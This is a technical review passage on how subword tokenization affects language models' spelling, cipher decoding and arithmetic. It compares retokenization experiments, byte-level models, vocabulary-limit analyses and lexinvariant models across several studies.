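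A model of this type processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. At each layer, Yang and colleagues compared the hidden state of every character with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and noted the five best matches. They counted a word's usual token as recovered if it appeared among these matches. At the best layer, Gemma recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama 56% to 71% and Qwen 51% to 55%, depending on the set of questions. Gemma recovered most of them in the early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter there and many more in the middle and later layers.

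Finding a token in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model uses it. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the recovered tokens and measured the effect on accuracy. For every character of a word, they changed the hidden state *h* to

h − ⟨h, w⟩w,

where *w* is the direction in the model's internal space that stands for the word's token, and ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far *h* points that way. If *w* has length one, this removes exactly the part of *h* that represents the token and leaves the rest alone. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, removing the quarter of the tokens that it recovers early did most of the damage. Each intervention continued to the last layer, however, so an early start also meant more changes, and some of the difference may be due to their number rather than their timing.

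To see how the characters combine, Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between characters of the same word. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Blocking it did the most harm in the early layers, and blocking it in the first five layers alone reduced the number of recovered tokens in all three models. In one example, they asked "What is the capital of France?" and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The most likely answers were still capitals, so the intervention had left the rest of the question intact.

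Token recovery poorly predicts how well different kinds of model handle separate characters. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost much more accuracy. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, however, larger models recovered more tokens in the early layers and lost less accuracy.

Word recovery could work differently for common and rare strings, because a common word usually has its own token to recover, while a rare word has only fragments. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since they grouped their results by token length rather than frequency. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover, which would put long common words at a disadvantage. Qwen recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters. Word recovery also makes it harder to separate the effects of the tokenizer from those of the prior, because the model uses an ability learned in training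 to rebuild units from the tokenizer's vocabulary, even when the input has no multi-letter tokens.

### Random strings compared with real words

Edman and colleagues compared more directly how well models can use the letters in probable and improbable strings. They repeated their letter tasks, except those on similarity, with strings of random consonants such as "fxqg" in place of common words. The random strings averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for the words. The models did at least as well on the random strings as on the words in every task except one.

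Most of these tasks are weak tests of the effect of output probability, because the answer is odd in both conditions. Deleting a letter from a common word, for example, usually gives a non-word too. The comparison therefore mostly isolates access to letters, and models had no worse access to the letters in improbable strings. So hidden spelling alone should slightly reduce the output-probability effect or leave it unchanged.

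The exception was joining separated letters into a string, where accuracy was lower for random consonants than for letters that spelled a common word. The two conditions also differ most in output probability on this task. Given "c q n r w", a model would occasionally write "conquer". This kind of mistake was particularly common in Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy fell the most. Hidden letters cannot explain the answer, which adds vowels and omits the "w", because every letter was visible in the prompt. The correct string would have taken more tokens than a common word, which may have contributed to the lower accuracy. But an error in going from one token to the next would seldom produce a real word, whereas a bias toward common text would. Decoding a cipher ends with the same step of joining letters into a string that may or may not be a word.

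*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests newer open models on random and English strings. In its valid answers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made no errors when counting the characters in random strings (average error 0.00 ± 0.00) and a few when counting those in English strings (0.07 ± 0.74). This model reasons in writing before it answers, so it can list the letters first.

Tokenizers split random consonants into much smaller pieces than rare words, so the two differ in more than probability. The acronym task of McCoy and colleagues avoids this problem by matching token counts. In that task, rare input words significantly lowered accuracy only for GPT-3.5. Unequal access to letters may therefore have been a problem for the weaker model, but the task tests only first letters, which are probably the easiest to learn.

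## Experiments that split the same text differently

A researcher can keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens, rather than matching token counts across different texts. This retokenization leaves the model, the question and the correct answer unchanged, so any change in accuracy must come from the split.

### Ways to re-split a string

Most experiments choose the new split at random. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that takes each token of the canonical split and chooses, with equal probability, among all the ways to spell it with tokens from the vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, "there" has five splits: the whole word; t, here; t, her, e; t, he, r, e; and five single letters. The program therefore leaves the word whole one time in five, whereas choosing the first token by a coin toss between "t" and "there" would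 leave it whole half the time.

A character-level split goes further and makes every character its own token. For plain English text, no split has more tokens.

Both methods require a model that accepts token numbers as input, which in practice means an open model. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted only text, so Singh and Strouse forced a different split by typing commas into numbers. Adding separators is a less precise method because it also changes the string. An improvement might come from the new grouping, the extra tokens, or the commas themselves, which are common in written numbers. Typos are even less precise because they usually break a word into other tokens but can also change its meaning. Jain, Day and Can (2026) used typos only as a comparison for retokenization in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*.

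### Accuracy on re-split questions

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further on examples of instructions with good responses) on 20 benchmarks, including school science exams, trivia, maths problems and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Character-level splits | Character-level, multiple choice only | Character-level, short answers only |
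|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

The best-known figures, 93.4% and 90.8%, are for the most robust of the three models. They are also ratios to the model's normal score, which understate losses on multiple-choice tests. With a character-level split, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell from 68.2% to 44.2%, or 65% of its normal score. But guessing would score 25%, so Llama kept only 44% of its lead over guessing.

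Models that scored higher with normal tokenization generally lost less, and finer splits lowered scores more. Zheng and colleagues also skipped some of the tokenizer's merges at random to produce splits of many lengths. Performance generally fell as the number of tokens rose.

Qwen lost less than a tenth of its score on average when every character was a separate token, which for English can mean nearly five times as many tokens. This is further evidence that the slightly smaller tokens in the ciphertext of McCoy and colleagues' improbable sentences did not cause GPT-4's drop in accuracy. The comparison is loose, because a model can misread some letters of a trivia question and still answer it, but one misread letter can spoil a decoded sentence.

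### Tasks that improve under another split

Zheng and colleagues also designed four tests in which they expected a different split to help, and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B. They used character-level splits for the first three and grouped digits in threes from the right for the last.

| Task | Normal split | New split | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | 7.0 | 11% |
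| Write words whose first letters spell a random string, such as "isman" | 49.7% | 57.4% | 7.7 | 16% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% | 14.3 | 21% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | 33.7 | 92% |

The summary of *Broken Tokens?* reports these results as improvements of up to 14% on string manipulation and code understanding and 33% on arithmetic. These figures are percentage points, and the 14-point gain is from the code task. The two string tasks gained only about half as much.

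On CUTE, the benchmark of letter and word tasks described earlier, character-level splits lowered all three models' scores, by 5.7 points (OLMo) to 15.3 points (Llama). The overall score includes whole-word tasks, where separate letters do not help, so scores on the letter tasks may have fallen less. Still, giving a model separate letters is not a general fix for spelling problems.

Llama still got more than a quarter of the words wrong in the counting task when every letter was its own token, which suggests that hidden letters were not its only obstacle. The small gain of seven points probably underestimates the harm that hidden letters do, because the new split also introduces problems that reduce the gain. The model was not trained on text split this way, and it partly regroups the letters into words anyway.

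### Digit groups and the errors they cause

The arithmetic result builds on Singh and Strouse's experiments with the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, each after eight solved examples. Adding commas to the numbers, which makes the tokenizer group digits from the right, raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

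Singh and Strouse then tested other explanations for why the commas helped. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, even though people rarely write numbers like 8#302#080, so the gain probably did not come from the familiarity of the comma format. To test whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more steps in which to compute, Singh and Strouse put separators into numbers grouped from the left, such as 830,208,0, which adds the same number of tokens. Accuracy did not recover, and often fell. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help either. The grouping itself is therefore the most likely cause.

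GPT-3.5's errors depended on the length of the answer. With the usual grouping from the left, it did well when the sum had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers. When the sum had one digit more, accuracy fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. For the sum 11831536, which the tokenizer splits into 118, 315 and 36, the mistake would typically be in the first digit of 315. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, had no clear effect. Most of the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token.

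These errors are a good example of a tokenizer artifact. They occur at fixed places relative to the token boundaries, they nearly disappear when the digits are grouped differently, and the wrong digits show no obvious preference for common numbers. Singh and Strouse also looked for an effect of token frequency, using position in the vocabulary as a rough proxy, and found no strong one. GPT-4's errors on improbable sentences, such as "own" for "owl", are quite different.

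The models could also regroup the digits themselves. When the solved examples repeated each problem with commas before answering it, accuracy was almost as high as when the problem had commas from the start. Showing only answers with commas did not help as much. GPT-3.5 could therefore convert one grouping into the other in writing, but did not do so when computing the answer directly. The advantage of grouping digits from the right was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model.

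Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits without changing the string, so their result for Llama supports this explanation without the complication of separators. Llama still got about 30% of the problems wrong. This may be because its answers, which it presumably wrote in the usual groups from the left, did not line up with the regrouped numbers in the question.

### Why instruction-tuned models cope

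Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, do much worse. Zheng and colleagues gave them questions split into characters and measured what share of the output words were among the 10,000 most common in English. The best base model reached 32%. When asked for a recipe, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear". After supervised instruction tuning, the first stage of further training, the models wrote much more normal English.

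Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model in several ways to find out which part of the tuning matters. With the usual procedure, 79% of the words in its output were common English words. The result held when they replaced the special markers around each turn with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer", and when they trained the model to predict the instruction as well as the response. The figure dropped to 7% when they removed all labels and joined the instruction to the response. It was 18% when they kept the markers but cut ordinary responses in two and used the halves as "instruction" and "response". The model apparently has to learn that the prompt and the answer are separate turns, so the answer need not continue in the prompt's style.

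Two further tests suggest why this matters. In the first, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had to repeat a word split into letters and correct any typos. The base version was right 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%, so both could recognize the word. In the second, they had to choose the misspelled word from a pair such as "farmer", split into letters, and "farme", split normally. The base version scored 48.2% and the tuned version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat an unusual split as bad spelling. A base model continues a badly spelled text with more bad spelling, while a tuned model answers in normal English.

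On this account, much of the split's harm to base models comes from changing which answers are probable. A base model is trained to produce likely continuations, and correct English is an unlikely continuation of a text full of mistakes. Retokenization therefore changes some of what the learned prior depends on, even though the string stays the same.

Jain and colleagues studied the same ability in OLMo 2 7B throughout training. They compared the hidden state of a prompt's last token under the canonical split with its hidden states under many random splits. Both the average difference and the variation between splits shrank during pretraining but did not reach zero. In the final layer, however, the average difference grew. The model thus learned to treat different splits of a text as nearly the same, even though its training didn't deliberately include other splits. Jain and colleagues call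 this partial symmetry.

Jain and colleagues also gave the model 164 programming problems at several stages of training. With both normal and random splits, it solved more problems as training went on, and both rates jumped at instruction tuning. It did somewhat worse with random splits throughout. They conclude that robustness follows general competence rather than being a separate skill. This fits the finding that base models already recognize re-split words, and it suggests that part of the jump at instruction tuning comes from the model getting better at answering.

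Random splits occasionally led the model to a correct program for a problem it had not solved in repeated attempts with the normal split. But Jain and colleagues made 151 attempts per problem, each with its own split, and counted how often at least one of a given number of attempts succeeded. Almost any disturbance can produce an occasional success this way, so the result doesn't show that any particular split is better. The model solved more problems when the prompts had typos than when they were re-split. Jain and colleagues take this to mean that changing the text produces more varied attempts. The typos may also have done less damage, since they changed one letter in each affected token, while the random splits often broke tokens into many pieces.

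### Other languages and fragmented text

Most of this evidence is for English, which tokenizers split into relatively few tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six benchmarks. These are the average losses as a share of the normal score:

| Model | Random splits | Character-level splits |
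|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's performance dropped about twice as much as in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, though the benchmarks were different. Larger models were somewhat more robust. On one set of reading questions, random splits reduced performance by 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

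Ghosh and Jyothi found that models were more sensitive to re-splitting in languages that the tokenizer normally splits into more tokens per word. They found the same pattern within English. After a random re-split, models were more likely to get science questions wrong if the questions had more tokens per word, even after controlling for whether the model had answered them correctly with the normal split. An extra 0.1 tokens per word was associated with about 10% lower odds of a correct answer. However, English questions with many tokens per word also contain rarer words, so the models may have struggled with the rare words rather than with the fragmentation, which is the confound the experiment was meant to avoid.

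More tokens also make a prompt longer, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with random splits that had at most 5% more tokens than the canonical split. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.9% in English, from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. Over the 24 languages they list, the average loss was 2.8 points. For unrestricted random splits it was about 6.7 points, if the model was Qwen3 8B, as the scores for the canonical split suggest. Their conclusion that the loss largely persists at equal length is therefore too strong. However, splits of nearly the same length probably also change fewer tokens, so the smaller loss may not be due to length alone.

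Zheng and colleagues found that models were more robust when writing a short answer than when choosing an option. They suggested that a model benefits from reading its own normally split output as it writes. But Ghosh and Jyothi found short answers more sensitive overall, so this explanation needs more support before anyone applies it to long answers such as decoded sentences.

They also trained Qwen3 8B further on English questions split in many different ways, which they describe as an effective remedy. In the best version, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% under random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% under the normal split, so the gap between the two did not narrow.

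### Edits that change only the tokens

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked at what a model writes, whereas the experiments so far re-split what it reads. They took news articles, put brackets around 5% of the words (leaving out very common words such as "the") and asked open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only the words in brackets. They then compared the tokens of each bracketed word with those in the output.

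In each of over 11,000 trials, a model could replace the word, copy it with the same tokens, or write the same word with different tokens, which Ayoobi and colleagues call a phantom edit. For example, a model might replace the single token "unbelievable" with "un", "bel" and "ievable", or "HIV" with "H" and "IV". Phantom edits occurred in all four model families, and larger models did not reliably avoid them.

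Most phantom edits were less dramatic than these examples. Ayoobi and colleagues examined the ones by Gemma 3 4B in detail:

| Change in the number of tokens | Share of phantom edits |
|---|---|
| Same number | about 78% |
| More tokens | about 19.7% |
| Fewer tokens | 2.3% |

Swaps of one token for one other token made up 72.2% of the total. They attribute most of these swaps to pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space, such as "February" with and without one. The text in these cases is not always identical, because a space or line break may have moved. Some of the swaps may also be ordinary copying. Brackets can change whether a word has a space directly before it, and therefore which token the tokenizer assigns. A model that drops the brackets and copies the word would then appear to have made a phantom edit.

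Ayoobi and colleagues interpret phantom edits as cases in which a model wrongly "believes" that it has replaced the word. Their evidence is a second run in which they blocked the output tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to roughly 0–5% of outcomes, and most models also copied fewer words unchanged. However, blocking tokens that spell the original word makes it harder for a model to copy the word for any reason, so replacements should increase even if the models had never confused a new split with a new word.

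A phantom edit would not lower accuracy in a decoding task, because researchers score the text and not the tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave models ordinary questions and instructions and found that the models consistently wrote normally split text, even when the prompts had been re-split. Unusual splits may be more common in the replacement task because the instruction to change a word makes models less likely to copy it with its usual split.

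### Re-splitting and the output-probability effect

None of these studies tests different token splits of cipher, reversal or Pig Latin items at several levels of output probability. Their results therefore show how much models depend on a familiar split in general, but not whether they depend on it more when the answer is improbable.

Someone could fill this gap by testing an open model on the rot-13 versions of McCoy and colleagues' sentences, split both into the usual tokens and into single letters. If probable sentences only had an advantage because of how the tokenizer splits their ciphertext, the difference in accuracy between probable and improbable sentences should vanish with single letters. If single letters helped the model read the ciphertext, accuracy should rise on both sets, and the difference might narrow because the model would have to guess fewer words from context. If the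 difference stayed the same, that would favour an explanation based on the learned prior, which doesn't depend on how the input is split.

A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar split could cause more errors by giving the prior more influence. The split is itself improbable input and could make the ciphertext harder to read, so the model would guess more often. Since models tend to treat unusual splits as misspellings, they might also be more likely to "correct" an odd word such as "owl" to "own".

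Ciphertext is at least a good candidate for such a test, because the tokenizer already splits it finely. Splitting the enciphered speech discussed earlier into single characters would only about double its token count, while splitting the English version the same way would increase its count nearly fivefold. The change should therefore disturb the model less on ciphertext than on English.

Even this experiment would not change the tokens of the answer. A model that reads "bjy" as three letters can still write "owl" as one token, and it still needs several tokens for a rare name. Extra tokens in the answer are the closest alternative explanation to the learned prior, and re-splitting the input cannot test that explanation. To test it, a researcher has to control which tokens the model may write, or train models whose tokenizers split the same answers differently.

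## Models trained with different tokenizers or none

Training a new model with a different tokenizer changes the tokens in the answer as well as the prompt. The new model also gets as much practice with its own split as the old model had with the old one, so an unfamiliar split can't be the cause of a drop in accuracy.

In a byte-level model, every token is one byte, so a rare word has no more tokens than a common word of the same length. If such a model still decoded improbable sentences less accurately than probable ones, a subword vocabulary could not be the cause. McCoy and colleagues' sentences could be used for this test without changes. All three sets have the same average length in characters, and rot-13 doesn't change the length of a sentence, so a byte-level model would read and write about the same number of tokens in every set.

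The opposite result, a smaller accuracy gap in a byte-level model, would be harder to interpret. A byte-level model sees every letter, so it should have to guess less often, and its gap could shrink even if its learned prior were as strong as a subword model's.

Comparing the two kinds of model fairly is also hard. A subword token covers four or five bytes of English on average, so a byte-level model needs several times as many steps to process the same text. If both models train on the same text, the byte-level model uses more computation, and matching the computation requires making it smaller or training it on less text.

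### Separate tokenizers for reading and writing

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effects of reading and writing by using one tokenizer for the question and another for the answer. They trained small models of about 3.4 million parameters to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999. On each side of the equals sign, a number was either a single token or three one-digit tokens, which gives four combinations. For 347 + 231, a model might read "347" and "231" as whole tokens but write the answer as three digits. Training ignored the models' predictions of the question, so they learned only from predicting the answer.

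In the main experiment, the digits came in reverse order, units first, so the model could work through the columns as people do on paper, without needing a later digit to write the current one. With the training settings held fixed, models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, while models that wrote whole numbers learned much less reliably. Whether the models read digits or whole numbers made little difference in either case.

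Baeumel and colleagues explain this by what the model has to work out in each step. A model that writes one digit at a time has to find only that digit, and training corrects each one separately. When a model writes the whole number at once, it has to find all three digits together, and training doesn't show which one was wrong. Neither task is easier to guess, since random guessing gives the right sum one time in 1,000 either way.

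They also report the accuracy of the best saved versions of each type of model (five per type with the units first, four in the usual order):

| Reads numbers as | Writes the sum as | Accuracy, units first | Accuracy, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 99% | 96% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 99% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85% | 90% |

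With the units first, the two types of model that mixed digits and whole numbers were equally accurate, and only the models that both read and wrote whole numbers did clearly worse. These results don't show that writing matters more than reading. The results in the usual order fit that claim better, because the models that wrote digits were perfect however they read the numbers. But Baeumel and colleagues picked these few models for their high accuracy. The training curves and the findings from inside the models are stronger evidence.

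They trained probes to read the digits of the sum from the model's hidden state at the equals sign, just before it starts to answer. With the units first, the probes could recover all three digits from models that wrote each number whole. From models that wrote one digit at a time, they could recover the first digit, but the other two stayed close to chance. This pattern held regardless of how the models read the numbers. Models that write digits separately therefore seem to compute them one at a time.

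In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry from the later ones, so the model has to look ahead. The probes then recovered the second digit 29% of the time (up from 11%) from models that read and wrote digits, and 69% of the time (up from 12%) from models that read whole numbers but wrote digits. A subword model decoding a cipher has to look ahead in a similar way. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, it can't choose between the tokens "her" and "here" until it has worked out the fourth letter, a problem that a byte-level model doesn't have.

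Every sum was equally common in training, so this experiment has no probable or improbable answers. It is still relevant to the idea that rare words are harder to write because they have more tokens, since splitting the answer into more tokens made the task easier. If the same were true of ciphers, common words would be at a disadvantage, because the model would have to shift all the letters of a common word in one step to find the right token, but could decode a rare word piece by piece. Tokenization would then make the output-probability effect smaller. However, three-digit sums are far simpler than sentences, and numbers have no rare or undertrained fragments in these models.

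The result also affects comparisons between existing models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

### Strings just inside and outside the vocabulary

Training a separate model for every possible tokenizer would cost too much, but the way developers build a vocabulary provides a natural experiment. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens one at a time until it reaches a limit. If the limit is 32,000, the 31,990th string gets its own token and the 32,010th does not, even though the two are about equally common. Lesci and colleagues compared strings on either side of this limit using a regression discontinuity design. Economists use the same method to study the effect of a scholarship by comparing students who scored just above and just below the pass mark.

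Strings that have their own token are more common than strings that don't, so comparing all of one group with all of the other would repeat the confound. Near the vocabulary's size limit, frequency changes only gradually, so a sudden drop in probability there must come from not having a token. Lesci and colleagues looked at 5,000 strings around the limit and fitted a line that allows for the gradual change. They had to train their own models because developers seldom publish which tokens would have been added next.

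In a model with 57 million parameters, a string at the limit had a typical probability of about 1 in 2,300 if it had its own token and 1 in 40,000 if it was split in two, which is the 17-fold difference mentioned earlier. The difference was slightly smaller with WordPiece, another common tokenizer. It was also smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, perhaps because strings near that limit are common enough for the model to learn them well even when they are split. It changed little between vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

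Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model would give a string the same probability under any tokenizer. In their experiments, the difference in probability fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps but then slowly grew again. Larger models had a smaller difference, but it was a factor of roughly 2.7 in both the 340-million and 850-million-parameter models, and it did not shrink during training in the largest ones, so it is unclear whether the factor would be smaller in a model the size of GPT-4.

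This is the best evidence that tokenization by itself lowers the probability a model assigns to rare strings. But the penalty is small compared with the differences in probability between McCoy and colleagues' sentences. If splitting a token in two divides the probability by 2.7, splitting every token in an average sentence of 19.7 tokens would lower its log probability by about 20, while the high- and low-probability sets differ by 86. The estimate also applies only to strings near the limit, which are fairly common. A rare name with four or five tokens could have a larger penalty, since each extra split may lower its probability further.

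A tokenizer can also affect which answer a model gives without changing the probability of any string. A poster on an online forum illustrated this with an informal experiment on two small models trained on web text. One had an ordinary tokenizer, and the other always made a "c" at the start of a word a separate token. When sampling used the models' full probabilities, about the same share of words began with "c" in both. With common settings that favour the more probable tokens, the share rose from 4% to 10% in the model with the separate "c". That token combines the probabilities of all the words that start with "c", so these settings favour it over tokens for single words.

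Commenters objected that real tokenizers give common words their own tokens, so a short token seldom stands for many words in this way. One also pointed out that the settings favour any likely token, short or long, and expected other factors to matter more in practice. Several wanted a test on existing models. The experiment had only one main training run per tokenizer, so the exact numbers mean little.

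The mechanism could still matter for ciphers, because McCoy and colleagues made GPT-4 take the most probable token at every step. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to a common word that is a single token, and 30% to each of two rare names that begin with the same token. The names' shared first token would have a probability of 60%, so the model would choose it and then write one of the names, even though the common word was the most probable answer. In this example, tokenization leads to a rare answer, so it would weaken the output-probability effect.

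### Tokenizer features and general performance

If fragmentation were a major handicap, we might expect models to do better with tokenizers that use fewer tokens per word. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues tested this in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (October 2026). They collected 159 models in three groups, with tokenizers as the main difference between the models in each group, and ran them on 48 benchmarks in nine languages. They then calculated 29 proposed measures of tokenizer quality, including tokens per word and how well the splits follow the grammatical parts of words. None consistently predicted performance across groups, tasks and languages, and combining several measures didn't help.

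The choice of tokenizer can still matter. In one group of 14 models with the same design and training budget, average scores differed by 4.5 percentage points, but scores on a single benchmark differed by as much as 46. Vocabulary size may explain some of this, because a larger vocabulary adds parameters, and the models ranged from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters.

An average over many benchmarks could therefore hide a large effect on one type of task, such as decoding. Lopardo and colleagues also found that scores on spelling tasks were only weakly related to scores on other tasks. Their study is a reason to doubt any general rule that more tokens mean worse performance, but it doesn't show whether fragmentation hurts when a model has to write an improbable answer.

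### Byte-level models on spelling tasks

Most research on the advantages of byte-level models has measured how well they handle letters, usually with CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and editing tasks described earlier. Many current designs follow the Byte Latent Transformer of 2024, which reads and writes bytes but does most of its processing on groups of bytes. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that this model averaged only 54.1% on CUTE, so access to bytes does not by itself make a model good with letters.

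Some developers convert an existing subword model instead of training a new one. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level version of Olmo 3, an open model. The converted model scored 78.6% on CUTE, up from 56.9% for the original. But its further training included tasks generated with CUTE's own code, and the subword Olmo 3 reached 72.9% after the same amount of training on the same data. Only about six points of the gain therefore came from the change to bytes, and the rest came from the further training.

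*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a similar conversion of a much larger model (27 billion parameters). Its CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0%, and its score on a set of Chinese character tasks rose from 54.4% to 64.0%. Scores on tasks that edit whole words stayed level because both versions were already nearly perfect. However, the converted model lost some of its knowledge about Chinese characters. When both versions could reason in writing before they answered, their CUTE scores differed by less than two points (89.4% and 91.2%).

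A converted model may retain behaviour learned in its subword training, so models trained on bytes from the start are a better control. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of byte-level and subword models with between 200 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained both models in a pair on about the same amount of text, and later on tasks like those in CUTE. The byte-level models scored at least 99% at every size, while the subword models' scores rose from 70% to 81% with model size.

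Edman and Fraser trained several model designs on the same text, then trained them further on 500 examples of each CUTE task. These examples made up either all of the data in this second stage or 1% of it, with ordinary web text as the rest. The table compares their larger subword and fully byte-level models with the other pairs.

| Pair of models | Subword | Byte-level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
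| *Bolmo* | 72.9% | 78.6% | Converted model, with equal further training |
| *One Byte, One Token*, no written reasoning | 75.2% | 84.0% | Converted model |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 80.8% | 99.9% | Similar amount of text, more computation for bytes |
| Edman and Fraser, practice examples only | 46.4% | 97.5% | Same text, subword model trains 3.2 times as fast |
| Edman and Fraser, practice examples in web text | 33.1% | 55.8% | Same text, subword model trains 3.2 times as fast |

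The byte-level model did better in every pair, but the size of its lead depends at least as much on model design and training as on the use of bytes. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the models had very different amounts of training.

Edman and Fraser also tested designs that group bytes. The one closest to Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer scored 92.0% when trained only on CUTE tasks, but 17.8%, well below the subword model, when the CUTE examples were mixed into web text. Further tests on smaller models suggest that the main problem is attention between groups of bytes. When trained only on CUTE tasks, a model that used single bytes for attention in every layer and groups for most other processing scored 64.0%. A model with the reverse arrangement scored 1.4%.

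Extra computation may explain part of the advantage of byte-level models in other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that byte-level models predicted text better than subword models with a similar number of parameters, but worse than subword models with the same training budget. When they ran a subword model's layers four times for each token, most of the difference in predicting text disappeared. Byte-level models get a similar amount of extra computation automatically because they process about four times as many tokens. A study of ciphers would need the same control, because a byte-level model might otherwise do better on improbable sentences simply by having more steps to work out the answer.

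### The missing test of output probability

None of these studies tests whether byte-level models decode text less accurately when the output is improbable, and no other published study appears to either. High scores on CUTE show that such models can use letters, but not whether they would still write "own" for "owl".

A fairly simple direct test would be to train a pair of models like those of Wang and colleagues on ordinary text, then teach both to decode rot-13 using random strings of letters, so that the practice doesn't favour common words. Researchers could then compare the models' accuracy on the high-, medium- and low-probability sentences. If the byte-level model had a gap about as wide as the subword model's, subword tokenization would not be necessary for the effect. The task should be hard enough that neither model gets nearly everything right, because a byte-level model that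 scored 99% on both the high- and low-probability sentences would show no gap, however strong its prior.

The choice of byte-level model matters too. The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes by how predictable they are, starting a new group where the next byte is uncertain. It therefore probably splits improbable text into more and smaller groups, which brings back the link between probability and fragmentation that the test is supposed to remove. Wang and colleagues' models don't group bytes this way, but they have extra inputs that represent runs of five to eight bytes, and the models would get more training on common runs than on rare ones. Leaving these inputs out would make the test cleaner.

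Researchers may be able to test for this confound without training new models. Edman and Fraser cite earlier results in which ordinary subword models scored nearly 100% on spelling tasks in Amharic. This is probably because their tokenizers have no merges for the Amharic script and split it into single bytes, so the models would in effect be byte-level models in Amharic. Researchers could ask them to reverse the order of words in probable and improbable Amharic sentences of the same length. The test is limited because these models saw little Amharic in training, and their prior may therefore be weaker than in English.

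Even without a direct test, Wang and colleagues' results make it less plausible that errors build up over tokens. If every extra token carried the same risk, a sentence of 99 bytes would be far harder to write than the same sentence in 20 subword tokens, but most bytes are easy to predict from the ones before. In their byte-level model with about a billion parameters, 57% of the bytes in ordinary text needed less than 0.1 bits each, so the model gave each of them a probability of more than 93%. The difficult bytes were mostly near the start of words or other natural units. When Wang and colleagues averaged the bits over the bytes in each subword token, the distribution looked much like a subword model's. Splitting text more finely therefore seems to spread the same uncertainty over more tokens without adding much. These measurements are for predicting text, and decoding may be different.

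Their models also learned to form units of their own. When a model copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words. In another test, Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states within short groups of bytes and restricted 7 of the model's 28 layers to these averages. The model did nearly as well as before on several tasks, while the same change severely reduced a subword model's performance.

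A byte-level model might therefore still learn to group the bytes of familiar strings, and so handle those strings better than unfamiliar ones. The resulting gap would resemble a tokenizer artifact but would come from training. A gap in a byte-level model could thus have more than one cause, though a fixed subword vocabulary would not be one of them.

### Deciphering without fixed token meanings

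The models in *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) come closer to the cipher problem because they must predict text without being given in advance what any token stands for. In an ordinary model, a token's embedding is the same in every text. In a lexinvariant model, each token gets a random embedding that stays the same within a text but changes from one text to the next. The model treats "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as the same string, because a consistent swap of letters turns one into the other. It can learn what a symbol stands for only from where the symbol occurs.

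When tokens were single characters, a model of this type with 150 million parameters came surprisingly close to an ordinary one after a few hundred characters. After 511 characters, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options at each step) was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary model. With a subword vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the model caught up much more slowly, because most tokens occur only once or twice in a text of that length.

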